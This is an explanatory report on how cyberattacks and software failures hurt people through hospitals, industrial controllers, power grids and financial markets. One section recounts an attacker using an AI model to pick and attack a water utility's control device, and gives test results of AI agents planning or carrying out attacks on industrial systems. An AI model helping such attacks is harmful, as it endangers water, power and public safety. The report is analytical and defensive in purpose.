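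In September 2020, attackers locked the systems of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, apparently by mistake. Their ransom note was addressed to the university, and they handed over the decryption keys when police told them that lives were at risk, according to the blog post *when hospitals go dark*. By then an ambulance had taken a seriously ill woman to a hospital farther away, and she died. News reports around the world attributed her death to ransomware. German prosecutors considered whether the attackers had caused it but could not show that she would have lived if the ambulance had gone to the Düsseldorf hospital.

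The London investigators only had to identify contributing factors, whereas a prosecutor must prove that the death would not have happened without a particular act. The two findings therefore do not show that the London attack was more dangerous.

In 2019, ransomware locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days, and staff could not use the usual displays to follow babies' heartbeats during labour. One family sued, and *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes their claim that the missing display hid signs of an umbilical cord around their baby's neck. The child suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The family argued that a doctor who had seen the readings would have performed a caesarean section. Straw and colleagues say the case has since been settled, so the court will not rule on the cause.

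Digital services can fail without an attack. In September 2025, a faulty upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, stopped many of its customers' emergency calls from connecting, and people died after calls for help had failed. A phone company can search its records for failed calls, and police can then visit the callers. No such list exists for hospital patients whose test results were late. Even when call records show who needed help, someone still has to judge whether an ambulance would have arrived in time and whether its crew could have saved the patient.

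### Why so few of the dead have names

Reviewing files one by one tends to miss deaths that are detectable only in statistics, which largely explains why the estimate is in the dozens but so few cases have been named. Neprash and colleagues' figures imply odds of about three to one that a patient who died would have died even without the attack. The odds are nearer five to one with the higher baseline for patients who were still in a hospital bed.

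Each file also contains less evidence than usual. Dameff and colleagues point out that hospitals record mistakes and near misses on electronic systems, which an attack may also shut down. Paper notes from a chaotic week may not show when a doctor ordered a test or when the result arrived.

Hospitals also have reasons not to look closely for such deaths. Michigan Public (2023) lists fear of lawsuits, privacy law and damage to reputation among the reasons why data are so scarce. In posts that Straw and colleagues collected, some staff wrote that they had feared losing their jobs if they reported problems. The London death came to light because the trust routinely investigates unexpected deaths, whether or not anyone suspects a computer problem. Hospitals that investigate only after a complaint will usually attribute a death like that one to the patient's illness.

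## Commands sent to industrial equipment

In a waterworks or an electricity substation, a computer can send a command to a motor without anyone having to approve it, whereas a hospital that loses its computers still has doctors and nurses to protect patients from the failure. Over nearly twenty years, such commands have destroyed machines, cut off power and heating, and shut down a refinery. Nobody has publicly confirmed a death from any of the best-known attacks.

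### How a program gets the use of a pump

A sensor in a town's water tower measures the water level and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates pumps, valves or switches. The PLC starts a pump when the level falls below a set value and stops it when the tower is full. An operator, perhaps several kilometres away, sees the level on a screen and can change the set values or start the pump directly. An electricity substation works in much the same way, but instead of pumps it has circuit breakers, which are large switches that cut or restore the current. Engineers call this kind of arrangement an industrial control system.

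Many programmable logic controllers (PLCs) execute any valid command without checking who sent it. If the owner has connected a PLC to the internet, a stranger's program may be able to run a pump that the PLC controls. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, states that owners who leave maintenance to outside contractors may not know the connection exists.

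"Without actuators" describes what a program's makers gave it, but the program may be able to control much more. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, a blog post by the security company Insane Cyber, quotes the remark that an AI model has no eyes, ears or hands inside the plant, but can use the plant's own if it has network access. Plugging in a modem can give a previously harmless program the ability to empty a water tower.

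A program can also cause trouble by changing what the operator sees. In 2026 the FBI found that intruders in US government, water and energy facilities had altered the data on operators' displays, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Any harm then comes through the operator's actions, as with Leveson's pilot who does not know that the aircraft has stalled. The same article describes a sabotage program, with parts dating from 2005, that corrupted the results of engineering simulations without ever sending a command to a machine. Any physical damage would have come from engineers who trusted those results.

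### Machines that commands have destroyed

On 4 March 2007, in an experiment known as Aurora, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory tested whether commands alone could wreck a large machine. They sent the commands to a digital relay meant to protect the target, a 27-ton diesel generator. The generator shuddered, threw off pieces and poured out smoke, and within about three minutes it was beyond repair. It would have failed sooner if the researchers had not stopped to inspect the damage between rounds. No other machine was at risk, and no customer lost power. The researchers knew exactly how the generator was set up and nobody was trying to stop them, so the test proved that such damage was possible but not how hard it would be for an outsider to cause.

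Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially claimed responsibility (NPR, *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges over several months.

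Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken and went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet also spread to computers in many other countries, but it damaged nothing there because it had been written for the particular arrangement of equipment at Natanz.

In a recent case, an intruder changed the valve settings of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Help Net Security reports that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. The article mentions no injuries.

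### Homes without power or heat

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. More than two months later, the companies' control centres were still not fully working.

A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for roughly an hour. Staff again restored the power by hand. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had wanted to do far more. They had apparently tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would be at risk when engineers switched the power back on, but that part of the malware failed.

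In January 2024, during freezing weather, a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days. The controllers reported false measurements, and the system sent cold water through the radiators. The outage affected one part of the city and ended when staff repaired the controllers.

Nobody has published an estimate of how the cold affected health in Lviv, and it would be hard to make one. Perhaps 100,000 people lived in the affected buildings. At a death rate of about 15 per 1,000 a year, around eight of them would die in any two days. If the cold had raised that rate by a tenth, it would have caused less than one extra death, which no comparison could detect. The lack of recorded deaths is therefore weak evidence that the attack was harmless, especially for people who were old or already ill.

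### An attack on a safety system

Refineries and chemical plants usually have separate safety controllers, which shut the plant down when pressure or temperature reaches a dangerous level, in addition to the controllers that run the process. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi Arabian refinery found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had written specifically for safety controllers.

The Triton malware caused two emergency shutdowns at a refinery, in June and August 2017. The malware contained an error, and the safety controllers shut down the process when they detected an internal fault, as designed. There was no explosion and nobody was hurt. The refinery's owner has published no account of how long production stopped.

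The shutdowns were a relatively good outcome. If the malware had worked, the refinery might have kept running with safety controllers that the attackers could switch off, and an ordinary fault could then have caused a fire or a release of toxic gas. Investigators never established whether the attackers wanted such an accident. The attack shows that a safety system run by software can become a target, like the relay in the Aurora test.

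### The attacks of 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers reached the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They changed passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment remotely, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). Similar reports came from other states, and *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) mentions dozens of utilities in at least 12 states.

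The attackers affected the water pressure in some towns, and officials issued precautionary boil-water notices, according to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). When pressure in a pipe drops, dirty water can leak in from outside, so utilities often issue these notices before finding any contamination. Some utilities also took their systems offline and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). NPR found no evidence of dangerous effects on the water supply.

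According to Viakoo, no Minnesota city issued a boil-water notice. NPR reports that towns including Braham, Minnesota, had to use a backup water supply or issue a notice. Both accounts can be true if Braham used a backup supply and the towns that issued notices were outside Minnesota.

Estimates of the attacks' extent grew over the following months. In late August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the first federal count, saying that more than 100 internet-exposed water systems had been targeted in July (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). In December Dragos published evidence of a second, largely unnoticed wave that month. NPR's report on the research puts the total for both waves at thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries, in industries including water, oil and gas.

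In the second wave, the attackers left operators logged in and changed the machines' settings. Dragos thinks they were trying to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits, with little understanding of what the equipment did. A changed setting is harder to notice than a lockout because only somebody who remembers the old setting can tell that it is different. Worryingly, this wave stayed out of public view for months, although the attackers apparently achieved little.

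The Telegraph reported in August that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a UK power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. According to Sabin, the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. The shutdown reportedly did not affect the wider power supply. One security specialist told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group carried out the UK and US attacks, while Dragos found no clear link between the group behind the second July wave and a known Iranian group.

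### Which attacks involved AI

No attack that moved or stopped equipment is known to have involved AI. The well-known cases up to 2017 predate today's AI models, and investigators have not reported any use of AI in Lviv, at the Israeli food producer, at the UK plant or in the July water attacks.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help break into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water utility in Monterrey. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal, and that Anthropic's Claude identified a device connecting the utility's office network to its industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attacker then told the model to attack the device. The attempt failed because the utility used reasonably good passwords, and the security firm Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever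 saw the industrial equipment.

In the August advisory, five US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in sectors including energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies judged that the attackers were exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory lists damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences but reports no physical effect. The agencies did not say that AI had helped with the Minnesota attacks, which came about three weeks before the advisory and involved the same general kind of device.

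On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the warning, the tools automate everything from exploring a network to stealing data, while people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. Stealing data does not itself move any machinery, though the data can help someone plan a later attack on it.

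AI could have contributed to more attacks than investigators know about, since a PLC responds to a command the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* finds that the naming and structure of malware aimed at Israeli water plants are consistent with AI assistance, but it could not establish that AI was used. The malware could not have harmed anyone as written, because an error made it delete itself and its developers had not finished the part meant to raise chlorine levels.

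### Tests of AI models on industrial systems

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Three of the models succeeded in about 90 per cent of their attempts.

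Other models did far worse. Three that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the low scorers lacked the ability or refused the task. The researchers used a fairly simple setup, and the company's co-founder said better tools would have improved the results.

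The test measured planning and did not operate any pumps or breakers. A plan that looks complete can still fail at the first obstacle when someone tries to carry it out. Frenos also sells security testing to the owners of industrial systems, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

A model's planning score measures only one of the steps between an attempted attack and an injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces a sound plan 90 per cent of the time, that one sound plan in ten gets an attacker into a controller, and that one in 20 of those intrusions does physical damage. Then fewer than one attempt in 200 does damage. Raising the planning score from 30 to 90 per cent would triple the damage, but if attempts took so little money and effort that attackers made a hundred times as many, the damage would rise a hundredfold. The fall in the money and effort needed for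 an attempt may therefore matter more than the score.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, and a laboratory lacks the overnight staff who might notice an unusual reading. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that AI models can only write about such attacks.

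The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The tests simulated a 32-step attack on an office network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance improved steadily as the researchers allowed the models more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

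### What usually stops the harm

The most dependable protection is a device that no command can change. A relief valve on a pressure vessel opens when the pressure exceeds the force of its spring, and no program, AI or otherwise, can keep it shut. But a mechanical device protects only against the danger its designer had in mind, and the compressors in the Israeli food plant evidently had nothing to protect them from liquid carbon dioxide. Plants have also moved many protective functions into software. The August advisory lists interference with emergency shutdown systems among the possible effects of an attack, and AI could make such interference easier.

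Manual operation ended both Ukrainian blackouts and kept water flowing in Minnesota. It requires people who know the equipment and can reach it, and many organisations have too few of them. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The UK shutdown lasted twice that long. If AI lets a small group of attackers hit many sites in the same week, neighbouring utilities that would normally lend staff will need them for their own sites.

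Operators also switch to manual operation only when somebody notices a problem. Stuxnet showed the operators at Natanz normal readings while the centrifuges were breaking, and the second wave of attacks in July 2026 changed settings without locking anyone out. A model that can work out which readings an operator expects could help an attacker stay hidden longer.

The loss of a UK power plant had no effect on the wider supply because other plants had enough spare capacity to make up the difference. Grid operators keep enough in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large plant, but not of many at once. Attackers may also be able to disturb the balance between supply and demand by changing demand. Attacking many sites at once doesn't require AI. Dragos called the July malware unsophisticated, but it still contributed to attacks on thousands of devices. AI adds to this danger mainly by helping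 attackers adapt one attack to many kinds of equipment.

The differences between sites are probably the safeguard that AI weakens most. Two waterworks may use different controllers, pumps and chemicals, so a command that does damage at one may do nothing at the other. Help Net Security argues that this is why attacks on machinery have stayed rare even though many people want to carry them out. An attacker can easily send a command, but must understand refrigeration to know that a particular valve position will destroy a compressor, and that knowledge usually takes years to acquire.

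The security company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial controllers in 70 countries between September and November 2025. All the attempts to change anything came from one machine. Attempts to interfere are evidently rare compared with attempts to read data, though some attackers may be reading data now in order to interfere later.

Locking operators out of a hundred waterworks takes little skill if the controllers are on the open internet, but making the water dangerous at even one of them takes knowledge of that plant and its safeguards. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that disrupting industrial equipment at scale "now depends on exposure, not skill", but he was talking only about disruption. The July attackers, who had little understanding of the equipment, caused a great deal of disruption and no known destruction.

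AI models can supply some of that knowledge. In Monterrey, Claude recognised the importance of a device that the attacker had not been looking for, and the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory handled unfamiliar systems. But models still have to learn about a real plant from its data and documents, which may be out of date if, for example, a technician replaced a valve last year. A mistake can shut the plant down, as happened with Triton, and alert the staff.

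Attackers' mistakes and slow preparation have given defenders time. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* reports a wait of two years before the Triton attack and a year and a half before the attack on the Ukrainian grid. It argues that AI will shorten such waits, leaving less time to find the intruders. Experts told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that AI can also help defenders. But an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a utility may have to wait months for a chance to stop a pump and update its controller.

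The August advisory tells owners to make sure that nobody can reach their PLCs from the internet, which is one of the most useful protections and needs no update. The July attackers depended on controllers that anyone could reach, and a program that cannot reach a pump's controller cannot use the pump. For a small town, this protection may mean disconnecting a modem and sending somebody to the pump house more often.

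## How changes in electricity demand disturb a power grid

When somebody switches on a heater, a power station has to generate slightly more power. Millions of these small changes in demand normally cancel out. A program could disturb the grid by changing enough customers' electricity use at the same moment, either by sending them a message or by controlling their appliances. It would not need to send commands to the utility's own equipment, so taking the utility's controllers off the internet would not prevent this.

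### What the frequency shows

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to match what customers use from second to second. On most grids, most of the power comes from heavy rotors turned by steam, gas or water, and all the rotors on one grid spin in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America. When demand suddenly drops, the turbines keep pushing as hard as before, and the surplus energy speeds up the rotors. When demand jumps, the rotors lose energy covering the shortfall and slow down. The frequency therefore rises above 60 Hz when generation exceeds demand and falls below 60 Hz when demand exceeds generation.

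Small deviations in frequency happen all day and do no harm. If the frequency falls too far, automatic relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, which engineers call load shedding. If the frequency rises too far, other relays disconnect generators. *Historical Frequency Trends* (2017) explains that the grid has to stabilise before either happens. The report is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids.

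In the first moments after an imbalance, before any control has reacted, the textbook relation is:

**rate of change of frequency = (power imbalance × normal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)**

The power imbalance is generation minus demand, in megawatts (MW). System capacity is the combined rating of the running generators, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close enough to megawatts for this purpose. The inertia constant is the energy stored in the spinning rotors divided by that capacity, and is measured in seconds (Dulal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Inertia Estimation and Trend Analysis of the United States Power Grid Interconnections*). A constant of four seconds means the rotors hold enough energy to supply their full rated output for four seconds. The 2 is there because a rotor's energy grows with the square of its speed, so 2 per cent more energy means only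 about 1 per cent more speed.

### The loss of 1,500 megawatts in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Many such faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment kept trying to switch the line back on, and each attempt caused another short circuit. Voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. By the end, the grid had lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025.

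The data centres' own controls disconnected them from the grid, not the utility's equipment. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through a disturbance, and many switch back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some have controls that count the voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, keep the building on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

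The slide deck *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) shows that the lost demand was spread over about 60 connections, the largest only 85 MW. Losing any one of these would hardly have affected the grid. The losses added up to the output of a large power station because many of the controls reacted to the same dips in the same way.

Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a single grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. NERC's review does not give the grid's inertia that evening, so the calculation needs assumed values. Suppose that generators with a combined capacity of 500,000 MVA were running, with an average inertia constant of 4 seconds:

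(1,500 × 60) / (2 × 4 × 500,000) = 0.0225 Hz per second

At that rate the frequency would have risen by 0.047 Hz in about two seconds, 0.225 Hz in ten seconds and 1.35 Hz in a minute. NERC recorded a rise of only 0.047 Hz, to a maximum of 60.047 Hz, and a return to 60.0 Hz in about four minutes.

The difference arises mainly because the formula leaves out the responses that limit the change in frequency. Many motors use more power when the frequency rises, which *Inertia* (2018), a paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, calls load damping. Governors, which control the power of each turbine, begin to reduce output once the frequency moves outside a small band in which they don't respond. NERC puts the time for a full response at up to 30 seconds, depending on the type of generator. Operators then return the frequency to normal.

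The inputs are also rough. Counting only the 1,260 MW that left the grid at the third dip lowers the initial rate to about 0.019 Hz per second, and halving the assumed inertia would double the rate. The frequency also doesn't change everywhere at once. Dulal and colleagues studied 1,155 disturbances on the three main US grids and found that sensors near the source recorded a much faster change than distant ones. For the eastern grid, they got the most reliable estimates by averaging the change over three seconds. The formula shows how quickly the frequency starts to move, but it can't forecast the peak with any reasonable choice of inputs. The initial rate determines how long the controls have to act, which would be a tenth as long on an island grid with a tenth of the inertia.

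### False discounts and a simulated blackout in London

The data centres reacted to a real fault. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a lie could have a similar effect. In its scenario, somebody sends households a fake notice of cheap electricity during hours when demand is already high, and people who believe it run their appliances and charge their cars then. This is the clearest case of how words alone could affect a grid, because nobody breaks into a machine and the households do only what they are entitled to do.

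To estimate how many people would comply, the researchers showed 5,124 online participants a message offering half-price electricity. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. The message appeared to come from either a stranger or a friend, and some versions asked participants to click on a link. In simulations based on their answers, compliance was always higher without the link. Advice about fraudulent messages usually tells people to beware of links, so it may not help them recognize the more effective versions.

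People often overstate what they would do, so the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities in three ways. In the most generous version, a rating of 5 meant a 50 per cent chance of acting, and in the most cautious it meant 12.5 per cent. They then simulated the message spreading through artificial social networks of a million people, each of whom might forward it to up to three friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding because earlier research had found that few messages travel further. When 30 per cent of the population received the original message, between 9.4 and 26.8 per cent of people complied.

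The layout of London's local grid is secret, so Raman and colleagues built a substitute from street maps, assuming that power lines follow the roads and that every building is a home. In the model, a line switched off if its peak load rose more than 10 per cent above normal, and every home beyond it lost power. With electric cars in 15 per cent of homes, the estimated compliance rates produced blackouts for between 5.6 and 100 per cent of residents.

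The range is that wide mostly because the results depend on the model's assumptions, especially the 10 per cent margin. In one scenario the blackout reached 35.4 per cent of consumers with that margin, 5.9 per cent with a margin of 15 per cent, and 1.4 per cent with a margin of 20 per cent. Real cables can often carry a moderate overload for a while before they get too hot, so the model probably exaggerates how abruptly a neighbourhood would lose power. To reach 30 per cent of Greater London, an attacker would also have to fool the phone companies and news outlets that serve some 2.7 million recipients, and Raman and colleagues point out that the authorities could broadcast a warning.

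Starting another power station, the usual remedy for an imbalance, would not have helped, because the modelled failure was in overloaded local lines and not in the frequency of the whole grid. Many utilities already send customers genuine offers to shift their electricity use, and the researchers think this would make a well-copied fake easier to believe. Their best evidence for a defence supports investing in lines early. If the grid was ready for the number of electric cars expected five years later, fewer than 20 per cent of residents lost power even when everybody complied with the fake offer.

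### Hijacked appliances

A program that can switch appliances itself does not need to persuade people to do it. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who has taken over many internet-connected appliances with a high power demand, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them at the same time. The appliances belong to households, and the utility may not know that anyone has tampered with them. The simulations produced local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts.

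Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that this analysis left out the protections grids already have against accidents. They simulated similar attacks on a model of a large North American grid that included load shedding and other automatic protections. The attacks could still split the grid into separate parts or force it to cut off some customers, but the protections prevented most of the collapse the earlier study had predicted.

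The reply is convincing about total blackouts, since a relay responds to a sudden change in demand in much the same way whether a hacker or a broken power line caused it. It is less reassuring about the customers whom the relays cut off. Load shedding prevents a large blackout by deliberately causing a small one, and someone in the affected district may depend on a breathing machine at home. The protections are also designed for accidents, in which the disturbance is over once it has happened, while an attacker who still controls the appliances can switch them again.

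*Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a later paper by Soltan and colleagues, describes ways to divide output among generators so that a sudden change in demand does not immediately overload any line. It also describes ways to check in advance whether operators could clear an overload quickly enough. Running generators this way can cost more than using the cheapest ones, and utilities would pay any extra cost every day, even if no attack ever came.

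### Data centres and the demand of AI

The region's largest sudden loss of demand since 2024 also involved no attacker. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a line failed in northern Virginia and data centres again switched to backup power. The first group removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. That raised the voltage, which led more data centres to disconnect, bringing the total to about 3,800 MW. PJM (2026), which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, recorded a frequency of 60.092 Hz.

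This was about two and a half times the loss of 2024, but the frequency moved only about twice as far. Governors don't respond to small deviations, so the bigger disturbance may have activated more of them. The loss also came in two steps. For comparison, EIPC's *Frequency Response Working Group 2020 Final Report* (2020), by the eastern grid's planners, put the largest loss of generation in the previous ten years at 3,852 MW. Planners had long prepared for such losses of generation but, as NERC notes, not for large amounts of demand disappearing at once.

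In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability and said it had brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. In November, when it was asking for new rules, PJM (2026) described the same kind of event as a serious threat to the grid's reliability and safety. Both descriptions are defensible, since the grid coped this time and the data centres are still growing. But the second wave is a reason to be cautious about relying on automatic protections. The equipment in each building worked as its owner had set it to, and it made the disturbance on the grid larger by protecting the computers inside.

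*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by an engineer who designs data centre power systems, blames the copying of one design from site to site. In his view, no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated thousands of nearly identical devices with one another or with the grid.

AI can also disturb a grid without anything disconnecting. When a company trains a large AI model, thousands of processors calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models three patterns of demand that result: brief dips while the processors wait for data, bursts of work separated by idle intervals, and a steady alternation between high and low power. Using a finished model tends to cause smaller swings because fewer machines work in step.

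Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally swing slightly against one another. If demand rises and falls at close to the same rhythm, the swings can grow, as a child's swing goes higher with well-timed pushes. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) finds that AI work could cause severe oscillations of this kind over a wide area in future grids where data centres make up a very large share of demand. Measurements of AI training's electricity demand are scarce, so these studies rely on modelled patterns. They identify a mechanism that engineers should design against, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely it is to cause a blackout.

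*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training sites at 300 MW to 10,000 MW, with some sites of 2,000 MW already partly running, and warns that a software event can now become a regional frequency disturbance. The Virginia losses are not good examples of this, because both began with faults on power lines and apparently had nothing to do with what the computers were calculating. NERC also identified the demand lost in 2024 only as data centres, which do work unrelated to AI, such as storing photographs and running websites.

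*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists ways companies can smooth the power demand of AI training, including changing the software, limiting how abruptly the processors change their power use, and installing batteries beside the computers. Software can therefore reduce the swings that other software causes. However, the company that would have to pay for the batteries does not bear most of the risk.

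Regulators have begun to make large data centres share that responsibility. In July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards for these data centres. The proposed standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

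The first set of NERC standards was not expected to specify how large a disturbance a data centre must stay connected through. PJM's proposal would set that requirement from January 2027 for new sites, with an extra year for existing ones. PJM already supplies about 10,000 MW of data-centre demand and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. Changing a setting may be enough at some sites, but the engineer writing in POWER Magazine warns that some existing equipment cannot stay connected through a disturbance at all, and that some necessary design changes will take years.

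## Markets, banks and the health effects of lost money

A program can hurt people through a financial market only by causing a loss that then damages somebody's health, perhaps through stress or unemployment. Regulators have studied how software causes losses, and economists have studied how losses affect health, but mostly separately.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, recovered within minutes and closed 348 points down. The US regulators for shares (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon's events in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report.

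Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

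Trading volume was a bad guide to how many contracts the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold many for long, and they were soon selling them to one another. To take invented numbers, suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although nobody wants to own more of them than before.

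Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 per cent. In the last 14 seconds of that fall, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. One second later the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to rise.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but every firm that stopped left the market with one fewer buyer, much as the data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid by protecting their own computers. When some shares ran out of real offers to buy, orders to sell at any price went to placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and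 a few shares sold for a penny.

Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Regulators soon introduced a five-minute pause in trading of any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent in five minutes.

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on the large sale. It said the sale was ordinary hedging and made up less than 9 per cent of the volume during that time. CME was defending its own market, but the regulators' timeline partly supports it. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while the price was rising, so the sale can't have been enough to cause the crash by itself. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, also found that high-frequency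 traders did not cause the crash, since they traded in the same way as on the three previous days. It seems fairest to call the program a contributing cause, which did its damage because so many buyers were leaving.

### A false tweet and a forgotten program

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Although the hackers had no access to any exchange, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent, briefly taking some $136 billion off the value of US shares, and recovered within minutes. Many traders blamed programs that read headlines and sell without waiting for confirmation.

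Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, did not recover from its own error so easily. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order against the firm, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. The old code had used a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether the old code still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that used the same on-switch as the old code, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. When orders arrived on 1 August, that server started the old code, which kept trading because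 the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

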